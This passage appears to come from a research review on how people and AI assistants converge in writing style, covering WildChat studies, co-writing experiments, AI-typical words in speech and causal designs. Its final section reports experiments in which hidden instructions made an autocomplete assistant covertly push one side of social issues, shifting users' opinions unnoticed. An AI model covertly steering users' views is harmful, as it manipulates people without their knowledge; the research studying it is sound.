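Even a clearly positive score can be hard to interpret. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee calculated the score for 220,579 exchanges between film characters and found it positive for all nine types of function word. The characters can't adapt to each other, since screenwriters wrote both sides. The researchers concluded that people's sense of how dialogue sounds includes this kind of matching. When they compared each turn with a later reply from the same conversation instead of the next one, every score dropped, some sharply, so topic alone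 doesn't explain the result. The drop also means that the score mainly measures an immediate reaction rather than whether someone eventually comes to write like their partner.

### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

For each language, Blevins took up to 5,000 WildChat conversations with two to ten exchanges. These are the average directional scores:

| Language | Function words: ChatGPT | Function words: users | Nouns: ChatGPT | Nouns: users |
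|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .068 | .035 | .442 | .141 |
| French | .084 | .032 | .514 | .119 |
| Spanish | .070 | .028 | .471 | .113 |
| Portuguese | .048 | .022 | .437 | .107 |
| Italian | .135 | .052 | .414 | .119 |
| Russian | .093 | .034 | .542 | .135 |
| Turkish | .084 | .030 | .360 | .107 |
| Chinese | .050 | .016 | .590 | .144 |

Blevins used two English-only collections of human conversation for comparison, one of everyday dialogues and one from a technical support channel. People in them scored roughly as high as ChatGPT's users.

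ChatGPT scores higher than its users in every row, but the differences between languages don't mean much because the dictionaries differ. The Italian average covers five categories instead of nine, and one of them, quantifiers, is .337 for ChatGPT. In English, the function-word category with the largest difference was negations, at .213 for ChatGPT and .081 for users, while neither human collection showed a reliable effect. For prepositions the two scores were almost equal, at .022 and .018. Almost any long reply contains a preposition, so neither score could be much higher.

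Some of the asymmetry may not be adaptation. In the invented example, 70 of the student's turns lacked a hedge but only 40 of the assistant's did. That produced most of the difference between their scores, although the link between neighbouring turns was almost equally strong in both directions. The same could happen with function words in WildChat if users' messages lacked a typical category about twice as often as ChatGPT's did, which seems plausible given how long ChatGPT's replies are. This can't explain the asymmetry in nouns, because ChatGPT would have to use a typical noun, such as "market", in at least two thirds of its messages. But a long reply also has more room to repeat a noun from the previous message, and the scores aren't corrected for length.

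The same arithmetic complicates the comparison with human conversation. If nearly every message from ChatGPT contains an article, there are few messages without one to compare against, and users' scores come out low. A friend's short remarks often lack articles, so scores between people aren't lowered in this way. Users who score the same with ChatGPT as people do with each other may therefore be reacting more strongly. Blevins's conclusion that people accommodate ChatGPT as they would another person is plausible, but these scores can't establish it.

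Blevins also tested whether the scores rise or fall as a conversation goes on. Two parties, two kinds of word and eight languages gave 32 trends. Ten were significant at the .05 level and five at .01. Of the ten, four rose and six fell. Both parties' function-word scores rose in Russian and fell in Portuguese, and both parties' noun scores fell in Chinese. English users showed no significant trend on either measure.

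### Does the gap grow during a conversation?

Chen and colleagues approached the same question through their comparison of real pairs with mismatched ones. They fitted this regression to the function-word similarities from the 1,319 GPT-4o conversations:

*S* = β₀ + β₁ × Own + β₂ × Turn + β₃ × (Own × Turn) + *u* + *e*

*S* is the similarity. Own is 1 if the comparison is with the real partner and 0 if it is with the random one. Turn is the position in the conversation minus the average position. The coefficients then have these meanings:

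- β₀ is the similarity to a random partner at the average turn.
- β₁ is the within-versus-between gap at the average turn.
- β₂ is the change per turn in similarity to random partners.
- β₃ is the change per turn in the gap.

The term *u* allows some conversations to have higher similarity throughout, and *e* is whatever remains unexplained.

They ran it once for users' messages and once for GPT-4o's, over ten turns each. A user's turn 1 is their second message, since the first has no earlier reply to match. The number of conversations at each turn gives an average turn of 5.43. The user's gap is therefore .037 + .004 × (1 − 5.43), or about .02, at turn 1 and .037 + .004 × (10 − 5.43), or about .055, at turn 10.

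| | Gap at average turn (β₁) | Change per turn (β₃) | Gap at turn 1 | Gap at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | .037 | +.004 (*p* = .003) | .02 | .055 |
| GPT-4o | .068 | +.0002 (*p* = .90) | .067 | .069 |

GPT-4o's gap is 1.8 times its users' gap on average, but the ratio falls from over 3 at turn 1 to about 1.25 at turn 10. Its first reply, which the table leaves out, had a gap of .171. The model adapts most strongly to the opening message, then adapts less, at a steady level.

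This is better evidence that the AI adapts more than its users do. The cosine avoids a bias in the directional score, which automatically comes out lower for the party whose partner uses function words more often. Both parties also have a mismatched baseline.

The growth on the user side is small. When similarity to their own assistant is measured without a baseline, users moved closer in 50.2% of conversations. Only two of the ten categories of function word showed reliable growth: second-person pronouns ("you") and first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me"). Over nine turns, the growth for "you" is about 0.7 words per hundred, or an eighth of a word in an 18-word message.

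Chen and colleagues think this pattern counts against simple priming, because GPT-4o's replies are also full of articles and prepositions, but users didn't become more like their own assistant in how they used those words. They see the pattern as a change in how people present themselves, but concede that priming could be stronger for words with social meaning.

### What else could make the gap grow

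The growth depends a good deal on turn 1, the user's second message. Without it, the estimate falls from .004 to .002 and is no longer significant (*p* = .19). Chen and colleagues attribute this to reduced statistical power, but losing one turn in ten should widen the uncertainty by only about a sixth, and the estimate itself has halved. Much of the growth seems to come from the difference between the second message and later ones, which one wouldn't expect from a gradual drift.

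The random partners were drawn without regard to topic or position in the conversation. Suppose someone asks GPT-4o for help with a letter to a landlord. By the eighth turn, both may be drafting sentences that address the landlord as "you". Their pronouns would then match more than they did at the start, and more than those of a user and an assistant from a conversation about spreadsheets, even if neither had picked up a habit from the other.

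The results by topic make this a serious possibility. The gap didn't grow in conversations about coding or factual questions, but it grew by .008 a turn in the 626 conversations that matched none of the topic keywords. These include translation, role-play, brainstorming and casual chat. The gap in this group averages .018, so it would be roughly −.02 at turn 1 and .05 at turn 10, which means these users start out less like their own assistant than like a random one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people have more freedom to adapt when the task doesn't determine their wording. But these conversations probably also vary most in subject and form, so comparing them with random partners is riskiest here.

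Some user messages may contain AI-written text. The mean user message has 324 words and the median has 18, and Chen and colleagues mention long pasted prompts as a reason for the difference. They don't say how many of these prompts came from an AI, but people do paste an assistant's draft back in and ask for changes. Suppose a pasted passage scores .35 higher against the user's own assistant than against a random one. If the share of messages with such passages rose by ten percentage points between turns 1 and 10, that alone would widen the gap by .035, which is all of the observed growth.

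The pronoun result makes pasting less likely to be the main cause, because pasted prose would also include the assistant's articles and prepositions. Pasting could still contribute to the average gap, which is largest for those two categories. A researcher with the transcripts could check by removing every message that repeats a long run of words from an earlier reply.

Users also said "I" less as the conversation went on, with its share of their words falling by .0006 per turn. In the Switchboard telephone calls, which involved no AI, the share fell by .0010 per turn. Chen and colleagues describe this decline as a general effect of conversations warming up. On the telephone both speakers change together, but GPT-4o uses "I" sparingly from the start, so a user who says it less moves closer to GPT-4o without imitating it.

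Similarity to random partners was flat (β₂ = .0003, *p* = .72), which is a problem for that explanation. All of these users had the same model as their partner, so anyone who drifted toward GPT-4o's usual style should have become more similar to everybody's GPT-4o. Similarity to random partners would then have risen, and the gap would have stayed the same. The flat baseline suggests that users didn't move toward the model in general over ten turns, at least on this measure. It also means that the general fall in "I" doesn't explain why the gap grew.

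Other evidence suggests that people don't simply adopt the model's pronouns. *Human Alignment* (2025) reports that people playing a cooperative word game used more self-referential language with an AI partner than with a human one. This result compares AI and human partners, not earlier and later turns, so it doesn't contradict the decline within conversations.

### Why the two studies disagree

Blevins found no consistent trend over turns, while Chen and colleagues found a growing gap on the user side. Differences in the data may explain part of this disagreement. Both sets of conversations come from the same collection, but Blevins's were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and could be as short as two exchanges, while Chen and colleagues' were with GPT-4o and had at least five. An effect limited to two kinds of pronoun could also be hidden in an average over nine types of function word.

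The two studies also measure different things. Blevins notes that a steady reaction to each message can add up to growing similarity. Suppose the assistant uses "you" in 60% of its turns. Early on, the user says "you" in 25% of messages overall and in 30% of replies to a turn containing it, so the directional score is .05. Ten turns later, the figures are 40% and 45%. If the researcher subtracts the user's overall rate at each point, the score is still .05, although the user has moved almost halfway to the assistant's rate. The subtraction removes the change that a study of lasting convergence is meant to detect.

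Both results can therefore be correct, but the data only weakly support this way of reconciling them. The cosine between two texts doesn't depend on their order, so if users' habits had moved toward their own assistant's, their messages should have become more like both the reply before them and the reply after them. But the gap grew only for the reply before (the user's gap), not for the reply after (GPT-4o's gap).

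GPT-4o may have adapted less as its users came closer, which would hide the change. Its similarity to random users also rose slightly, though not significantly, which may have masked some of the change. Otherwise, the growth looks more like a reaction to what the user has just read than a change in how they write. But a stronger reaction over time should have raised the directional score, and English users' function-word scores didn't rise. No single explanation fits both sets of results well.

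In a larger study, *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) followed 15,881 English conversations from WildChat. They measured each speaker's similarity to the preceding turn by averaging four measures: word overlap, function words, markers of rapport such as thanks and apologies, and emotional tone. Users' similarity rose in 48% of conversations and fell in 52%, while ChatGPT's rose in 44% and fell in 56%. Users' similarity in function words alone showed no trend.

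Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret the overall decline as a failure of people and AI to adapt to each other the way people do. The majorities are very slight for such a conclusion, and the study has no mismatched pairs, so similarity to other people's assistants may have fallen as well. The study also compares the total rate of function words in each turn, so it would miss a user saying "you" more often and "the" less often if the total stayed the same.

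### Who follows whom in a shared story

Experiments in which a person and an AI take turns writing a story avoid some of these problems, because researchers can hold length and instructions constant. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026), 87 people each contributed ten turns to a story written with one of four models. Their turns averaged 26 words, and the models' averaged 29.

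Fundal and Bizzoni used sentence embeddings to compare each user turn with the AI's turn just before it and with the user's own previous turn. User turns were more similar to the user's own previous turn, by .012 (*p* = .005), although the AI's turn was more recent. The models' turns showed no reliable difference between similarity to their own previous turn and similarity to the user's. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had similarly found that characters in film scripts matched their own earlier lines much more than other characters' lines. It is also useful to compare the student's essays with their own earlier writing, since a small rise in similarity to the assistant means little if the student's prose varies that much from week to week.

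They also scored each turn from negative to positive by comparing its embedding with those of positive and negative words. The user and the AI each followed the other's tone, but the AI did so more. When the user's turn was one point more positive, the AI's next turn was .232 more positive on average. When the AI's turn was one point more positive, the user's next turn was .091 more positive on average.

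*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, added stories by pairs of people and by pairs of AI agents. Neighbouring turns were furthest apart in meaning when a person wrote with an AI, at .316, compared with .296 for two AI agents and .287 for two people. In the mixed pairs, the share of overlapping words was practically the same in both directions once length was controlled (.052 and .054). So the AI followed the user in tone more than the user followed the AI, but neither followed the other more closely in vocabulary. The answer to who moves toward whom therefore depends on whether a study measures tone or vocabulary.

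The additional pairs also made it possible to compare how people respond to an AI and to another person. Fundal and colleagues used a separate language model to predict each turn from the story so far, and calculated how much the most recent turn improved the prediction. This is the percentage by which it reduced the model's uncertainty:

| | Next turn by a person | Next turn by an AI |
|---|---|---|
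| Latest turn by a person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Latest turn by an AI | 12.0% | 38.4% |

In the mixed stories, the AI took up what the person had just written far more than the person took up what the AI had just written (30.0% against 12.0%). But the AI agents' turns depended heavily on the latest turn, whoever had written it, so much of this difference comes from how the models continue any text. The more informative result is that people built less on an AI's turn than on another person's.

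This doesn't necessarily mean they resisted the AI. The measure gives credit only for what a turn adds to the story so far, and the AI's turns mostly elaborated on what was already there. If a person introduces a dragon and the AI describes its scales, the next human turn may well be about the dragon, but most of the credit goes to the person who introduced it.

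## Separating the partner's influence from changes everyone undergoes

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, language models have been an additional source of shared drift. They now write a good deal of what people read, and some of the words they overuse have turned up in ordinary speech.

### Changes in published writing

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program for the Pew Research Center on about 490,000 English-language web pages from archive snapshots taken between 2021 and 2026. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, over a third did. The program flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so a small share of the flagged pages are probably false alarms.

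On pages published since the release, several habits typical of AI became more common, but not at the same time. These are uses per 10,000 words:

| | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-typical words ("delve", "tapestry") | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

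Use of the AI-typical words doubled within a year and has hardly changed since, while use of em dashes only began to rise sharply in 2025. A correction for drift therefore has to use data from the same months as the study and the same measure.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed over 880,000 texts in three studies. The first study measured how much complexity varied among the texts from each month, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, all from 2018 or later. This variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it was already declining, with a slope of −.0008 before the release and −.0022 after it, so over a third of the later decline continues the earlier one. Sourati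 and colleagues also describe an immediate drop at the release, but it was significant only in the news articles.

They also tested whether the monthly share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result deserves little weight, because the model behind it estimates about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

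In an experiment in the first study, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before the release, following neutral instructions such as "rephrase the text" or "correct the grammar". The meaning hardly changed, but the variance in complexity fell by 21–50% according to the paper's abstract, although the paper also lists a significant fall of only about 18%. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific abstracts, the variance rose, but not significantly.

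The other two studies examined how rewriting affects the signs of an author's traits in their prose. Programs trained to guess authors' traits, such as age, politics or personality, scored about six points out of 100 lower on rewritten texts but still beat chance. Some known links between word choice and traits disappeared, such as the one between gender and negative emotion words, but others remained, including the link between neuroticism and those same words.

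The rewriting experiment shows that models make texts more alike, but it doesn't measure people's own habits. The monthly trends come from real posts, but they lack a comparison group of people who didn't use AI. Variance also can't show whether writers are becoming more like a model or only more like each other.

### AI text mixed with human text

When a word becomes more common in published text, people may have started to use it more, or they may be publishing more text that an AI wrote. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, call this "human-authorship indeterminacy". Let π be the share of text that AI wrote, *a* the rate at which AI uses the word, and *h* the rate at which people do. The rate in published text is then

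*r* = π*a* + (1 − π)*h*.

The doubling in the Pew figures could come entirely from a change in π, without any change in how people write. Suppose AI wrote none of the new pages in early 2023 and a third of them in early 2026, while people went on using 11.9 AI-typical words per 10,000. To bring the total to 26.0, the AI pages would need about 54 per 10,000, or 4.5 times the human rate. That seems possible for words that are on the list because models overuse them.

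Removing the AI text with a detector doesn't solve this, because detectors also react to changes in human writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained a widely used method on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to human abstracts from 2020, before AI writing tools were in general use. The method attributed 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to AI, compared with 2.3% of those from 2010, because human writing had drifted over the decade. When Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to later abstracts, they estimated over three times as much growth in AI use as with a method that adapts to the texts it checks.

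In a study of convergence, if the student had come to write like the assistant even without its help, an AI-text detector might flag the later essays, and the researcher would throw out the evidence they were looking for.

Light AI editing is also hard to identify by style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones, and finds that the edited texts lack the consistent style of the generated ones. Saved prompts don't reliably show how much the person contributed either. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) examine scores that estimate the human contribution from how well a person's prompt predicts the final text. The same articles could average 85% human or 15% human, depending on which prompt was on record.

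A researcher who wants to know how people write now needs to watch them write. Failing that, unscripted speech is the next best thing.

### AI-typical words in speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used an audio classifier to screen out scripted podcast episodes and transcribed 737,083 hours of conversation from the rest. They compared the frequency of each word that GPT models favour with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words' frequencies chosen to track the favoured word's over the six years before ChatGPT's release. Any difference between the two after the release is the estimated effect.

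In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%), then fell to 15% below it by early 2026. The decline began as the press started mocking the word as a sign of AI writing, and later GPT models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Of the 36 words that GPT models favour most, 28 became more common relative to their controls. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date.

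Anderson and colleagues compared 22.1 million words from episodes of the same 17 podcasts before and after 2022. The frequency of 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% on a weighted average, while that of 87 synonyms rose by about 3%. The 3% rise could be chance. The changes varied by word, with "surpass" more than doubling and "crucial" falling by a quarter.

This is much better evidence that people's own language has changed, but neither study shows which speakers used ChatGPT. A host might have picked up "delve" from a guest. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one randomly chosen word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the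 alternative 23% of the time. Direct contact with a chatbot can evidently change which words people use, at least for a few minutes. But any chatbot with the same instructions would presumably have had the same effect, so this is evidence that people move toward a model in general, not that anything specific to a pair has developed.

### Choosing what to compare with

The most obvious control is a group of people who don't use the assistant and who write on the same topics on the same dates. The researcher subtracts their change from the users' change:

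(users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before).

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used the assistant, even if they wrote differently at the start.

Two studies of scientific writing compare AI-assisted work with other work from the same period. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) measures how similar abstracts are to GPT's revisions of them. After ChatGPT's release, the similarity rose for authors who used GPT and stayed level for those who didn't. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.65 million articles with authors from non-English-speaking countries. Relative to other articles in the same journal and year, AI-assisted ones moved closer to American scientific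 writing by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

American scientists use AI too, so the target, American scientific writing, was also changing. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore scored every article against American papers from 2021 as well, and found much the same pattern. A test of the student needs a fixed target for the same reason.

Both studies, however, identify AI users from the same text they score. Filimonovic and colleagues counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained even one word from a list of AI-typical terms whose use had at least quadrupled in that field. *Divergent LLM Adoption* uses a classifier trained to recognise GPT's revisions. An author who had come to write like GPT unaided would count as a user, leaving only people whose prose doesn't look like GPT's as non-users. Some of the difference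 between the groups therefore comes from how they were selected. Account logs or assigned access would avoid this because they identify users independently of how they write.

People who use a different company's model are a useful second control. They also question an assistant and read its long, tidy answers, so if they move as far toward the assistant being studied as its own users do, the cause is something assistants have in common. If they move less, the difference is due to the particular model. The differences between the models have to be measured at the time of the study, because an update can change a model's habits. GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" in scientific abstracts about 380-fold, while GPT-5 uses the word less than people do.

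Half a dozen essays from the year before the student had an account would show whether their style was already drifting toward the model's. One earlier essay isn't enough, because a difference between it and a later one could reflect an unusually good or bad week rather than a trend.

Researchers can also stagger when people start using the assistant. Suppose sixty students want to use it, and a lottery decides which half gets it in January and which in March. Through January and February, researchers can compare the first group with non-users who are equally keen. Once the March group starts, researchers should compare its change only with that of people who are still waiting, because the January group may still be changing and subtracting its change would hide part of the effect. Several start dates also help to separate the effects of time spent with the assistant from those of events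 on particular dates, such as an exam or a model update.

### Splitting the change into three parts

Suppose every user has a copy of the same model, with its own memory of that user. The researcher collects a frozen target from each copy and scores everyone's unaided writing against these targets, before and after. Three average changes matter:

- Δ*own* is the change in users' similarity to their own assistant's target.
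- Δ*other* is the change in users' similarity to the targets of assistants that other people used.
- Δ*non* is the change in non-users' similarity to the same set of targets.

The first can always be rewritten as

Δ*own* = Δ*non* + (Δ*other* − Δ*non*) + (Δ*own* − Δ*other*).

This is only arithmetic, since the added terms cancel. It becomes informative if each change has a simple make-up. Let *d* be shared drift, *g* general movement toward the model, and *p* the part specific to the pair. Non-users undergo only the drift. Users drift too, and also move toward every copy of the model. Toward their own copy they move by the extra amount *p*. So

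Δ*non* = *d*

Δ*other* = *d* + *g*

Δ*own* = *d* + *g* + *p*.

Subtracting each line from the one below it gives *g* = Δ*other* − Δ*non* and *p* = Δ*own* − Δ*other*. The estimate of *g* is the difference-in-differences between users and non-users, and the estimate of *p* is how much the within-versus-between gap grows from the first measurement to the last. A later section works through a numerical example.

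We can divide *g* further by also measuring users of another model. If their similarity to the same targets changes by *d* + *c*, then *c* is movement toward habits both models share, and *g* − *c* is movement toward this model in particular.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The estimate of *g* assumes parallel trends: without the assistant, users would have drifted by the same *d* as non-users. But people choose whether to use AI, and that choice is related to how their writing is developing. In *Divergent LLM Adoption*, junior researchers were using GPT for their abstracts at nearly three times the rate of senior ones by the end of 2023, and non-native speakers used it more than native speakers. GPT's revisions also resembled senior authors' abstracts on 8 of 11 measures of style. A junior researcher who was simply learning the conventions of the field would therefore move toward GPT's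 style without using it. If this adds an amount *h* to the users' change, the estimate of general movement is *g* + *h*.

Comparing heavy users with light users has the same weakness. Students who open the assistant every night may have just started a difficult course, and the course, rather than the assistant, may be changing their prose.

Measurements from before the assistant arrived can reveal such a problem, though they can't rule it out. Filimonovic and colleagues found no difference in trend between flagged and unflagged articles from 2021 to 2022, but that compares only two years. The people in each group also change over time. A flagged article from 2021 came from someone who liked words such as "delve", while many flagged articles from 2024 came from people who had AI help. Following the same individuals avoids this change, and assigning access by lottery also removes self-selection.

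Even a lottery doesn't guarantee that the control group avoids AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 6.6% of the control group's text. Some of those students may have used AI, while others may have been flagged falsely, for example because their natural writing resembles AI text. The researcher should still compare everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it. Dropping control students whose essays look artificial would reintroduce self-selection and might remove students whose writing has changed through cultural drift.

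Spillover occurs when non-users pick up changes from users. Classmates read each other's drafts, so a phrase that one of them got from the assistant can spread to others. If non-users change by *d* + *s* instead of *d*, where *s* is what they picked up from users, the estimate of general movement falls to *g* − *s*. With enough spillover, the estimate would be zero even if the assistant had changed the whole class. Assigning the assistant by class or school, rather than by individual, keeps most of this contact within one group.

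Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that models can make expression more uniform even among people who only read AI text. If users and non-users read the same websites, this influence belongs in *d* and cancels. But *g* then measures only what using the assistant adds for someone who already reads AI text, which could be much less than AI's total effect on their writing. Around half of American adults now use chatbots, so a group with no exposure to AI text would be hard to find and unusual in other ways.

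Yakura and colleagues faced the same problem with words instead of people. If speakers say "delve" more, they may say "explore" less, and a synthetic control containing "explore" would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect on "delve". They excluded each word's 20 closest neighbours in meaning from its control, and used only words that GPT neither overuses nor underuses. They acknowledge that ChatGPT could still affect the remaining words.

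Self-selection and spillover distort the estimate of *p* less. If *h* makes a user more similar to every copy of the model, it appears in both Δ*own* and Δ*other* and cancels out. Non-users don't enter the calculation, so *s* has no effect on it.

When the target is frozen matters more here. Suppose the student starts using semicolons in week six for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The assistant stores the newer essays in its memory and starts using semicolons too, so a target frozen in week twelve will contain them. The student's last essay will then be closer to that target than the first essay was, and closer to it than to the targets from other people's assistants. This looks like dyad-specific convergence, although only the assistant adapted. Freezing the target on the first day prevents this, but the copies of the assistant have no history then, so there is nothing specific to converge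 on.

A compromise is to take the targets in, say, week four and measure the change in students' writing from week four to week twelve. Nothing the student does later can then affect the target. But the test misses whatever the student picked up in the first month, when most of the change may happen. It also can't rule out that the student was already starting to use semicolons by week four and the assistant had noticed the first few. Randomly giving some users an assistant with another person's information addresses this problem more directly.

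### What mismatched pairs cancel out

When all the assistants in a study are copies of one model, Δ*own* and Δ*other* both contain *g*, so the comparison with mismatched pairs removes it. This helps in testing the claim about the student and this particular assistant, because *g* isn't specific to that pair.

Removing *g* is a loss if the question is whether AI changes how people write. A school deciding whether to allow the assistant presumably cares about *g* at least as much as *p*. Adding more users of the same model doesn't reveal *g*, since Δ*other* measures only the sum *d* + *g*. The flat similarity to random copies of GPT-4o that Chen and colleagues found suggests only that this sum was close to zero. Without non-users for comparison, the study can't rule out that *d* and *g* offset each other.

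Using several models in one study can create the opposite error. If the mismatched assistants run on another company's model, the difference between Δ*own* and Δ*other* becomes *p* + (*g* − *c*) instead of *p*, so habits the student would have picked up from any copy of their own model look specific to the pair. Users of other models therefore belong in a group separate from the mismatched partners.

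General movement toward one style would reduce the kind of variance Sourati and colleagues measured, while dyad-specific convergence pulls each user toward a different assistant and could leave a class of students less alike than before. A fall in variance across a population is therefore no evidence that people are converging on their own assistants.

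## What co-writing experiments show about AI suggestions and opinion

Researchers can randomize what an assistant suggests as well as who gets one. If half the participants write with a model whose suggestions support one side of a question and half with a model whose suggestions support the other, shared drift can't explain a difference in their opinions afterwards. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with autocomplete, which shows a possible ending to a sentence in grey text, and then asked participants for their opinions.

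### Two assistants with hidden instructions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran what seems to be the first co-writing experiment on a public issue. Earlier work had found that slanted suggestions can affect reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. They chose the question because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think about it. 507 participants wrote alone, 508 wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 wrote with one that criticised it.

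The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now many generations old. When someone stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the program prompted the model to continue the essay. The suggestion began to appear letter by letter about a second and a half into the pause and grew to at least two sentences if the person waited. People could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, request another or keep typing.

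To slant the suggestions, the program added a hidden instruction before the text of each essay it sent to GPT-3, either "Explain why social media is good for society" or the same with "bad". In early trials, the model's suggestions shifted to the participant's view whenever the participant argued strongly against the assigned one. The researchers then inserted a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence, to continue an essay on why social media is good, or bad, which limited how far the model could adapt to the participant.

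Judges rated a sample of the suggestions to check that this had worked. They found that 86% of complete suggested sentences supported the assigned side, compared with 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

Jakesch and colleagues call this influence latent persuasion. A model can shift opinions just by offering some views more often than others, perhaps without anyone having planned it, whereas an advertiser writes a message to convince someone. They compare latent persuasion to default options, which affect what people choose by making one choice easier.

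### Essays that two parties wrote

A separate group of 500 people judged the 9,223 sentences in the essays. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each one argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When two judges marked the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

People who wrote alone called social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to call it good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to call it bad. These multiples come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios. If so, people with the favourable assistant called social media good in about 44% of their sentences, and people with the critical assistant called it bad in about 55%.

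The researchers also scored each sentence 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for anything else. With either assistant, the average essay moved about .29 toward the assistant's side. The table shows this shift in standard deviations, along with results for people who wrote quickly or slowly and for a later survey question.

| Measure | Shift toward the assistant's side, compared with writing alone |
|---|---|
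| Essays, everyone | .50 |
| Essays that took under 160 seconds | about .66 |
| Essays that took four to six minutes | .34 |
| Survey answer, favourable assistant | .22 |
| Survey answer, critical assistant | .19 |

Quick writers moved more, which suggests that some people accepted suggestions to get the task over with. But writing time wasn't randomly assigned. People who accept a lot of text also finish sooner, so the quick writers in the assistant groups may differ from the quick writers in the control group in other ways.

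Most participants didn't accept every suggestion they saw. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote 25% jointly with the model and accepted 11.5% whole from the model. About one in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

The essays are therefore poor evidence about the people who wrote them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, later analysed the logs of 1,291 of these sessions and found that participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. Judging by the raters' labels, suggestions scored between .5 and .8 in the intended direction. The accepted text alone would move the average essay by .16 (.31 × .5) to .25 (.31 × .8), even if participants wrote the rest exactly as they would have without an assistant. That is more than half of the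 .29 that Jakesch and colleagues observed.

### What people said afterwards

The survey doesn't have this problem, because participants answered it without the assistant. Among those who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society and 33% said it isn't. Among those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. The critical assistant moved answers about as far in the other direction.

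Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant supported, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, so asking people whether an AI has influenced them evidently cannot replace comparison with a control group.

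People's reports of their earlier opinions weren't reliable either. The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a position may feel bound to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistants had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Since random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start, people probably remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. Subtracting remembered opinions from current ones would therefore have hidden most of the shift. The same problem weakens a secondary finding, that people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their view, because the researchers used remembered opinions to determine which participants agreed with their assistant.

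### More topics, and the same arguments as a list

One question about social media is a narrow basis for a general claim. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested five more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. Dolan (2026) describes the groups and results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

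In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone later answered a survey that mixed the key question with questions on unrelated topics.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so half a point is half the distance from "not sure" to the next answer. The assistant also shifted people's opinions more than the list did.

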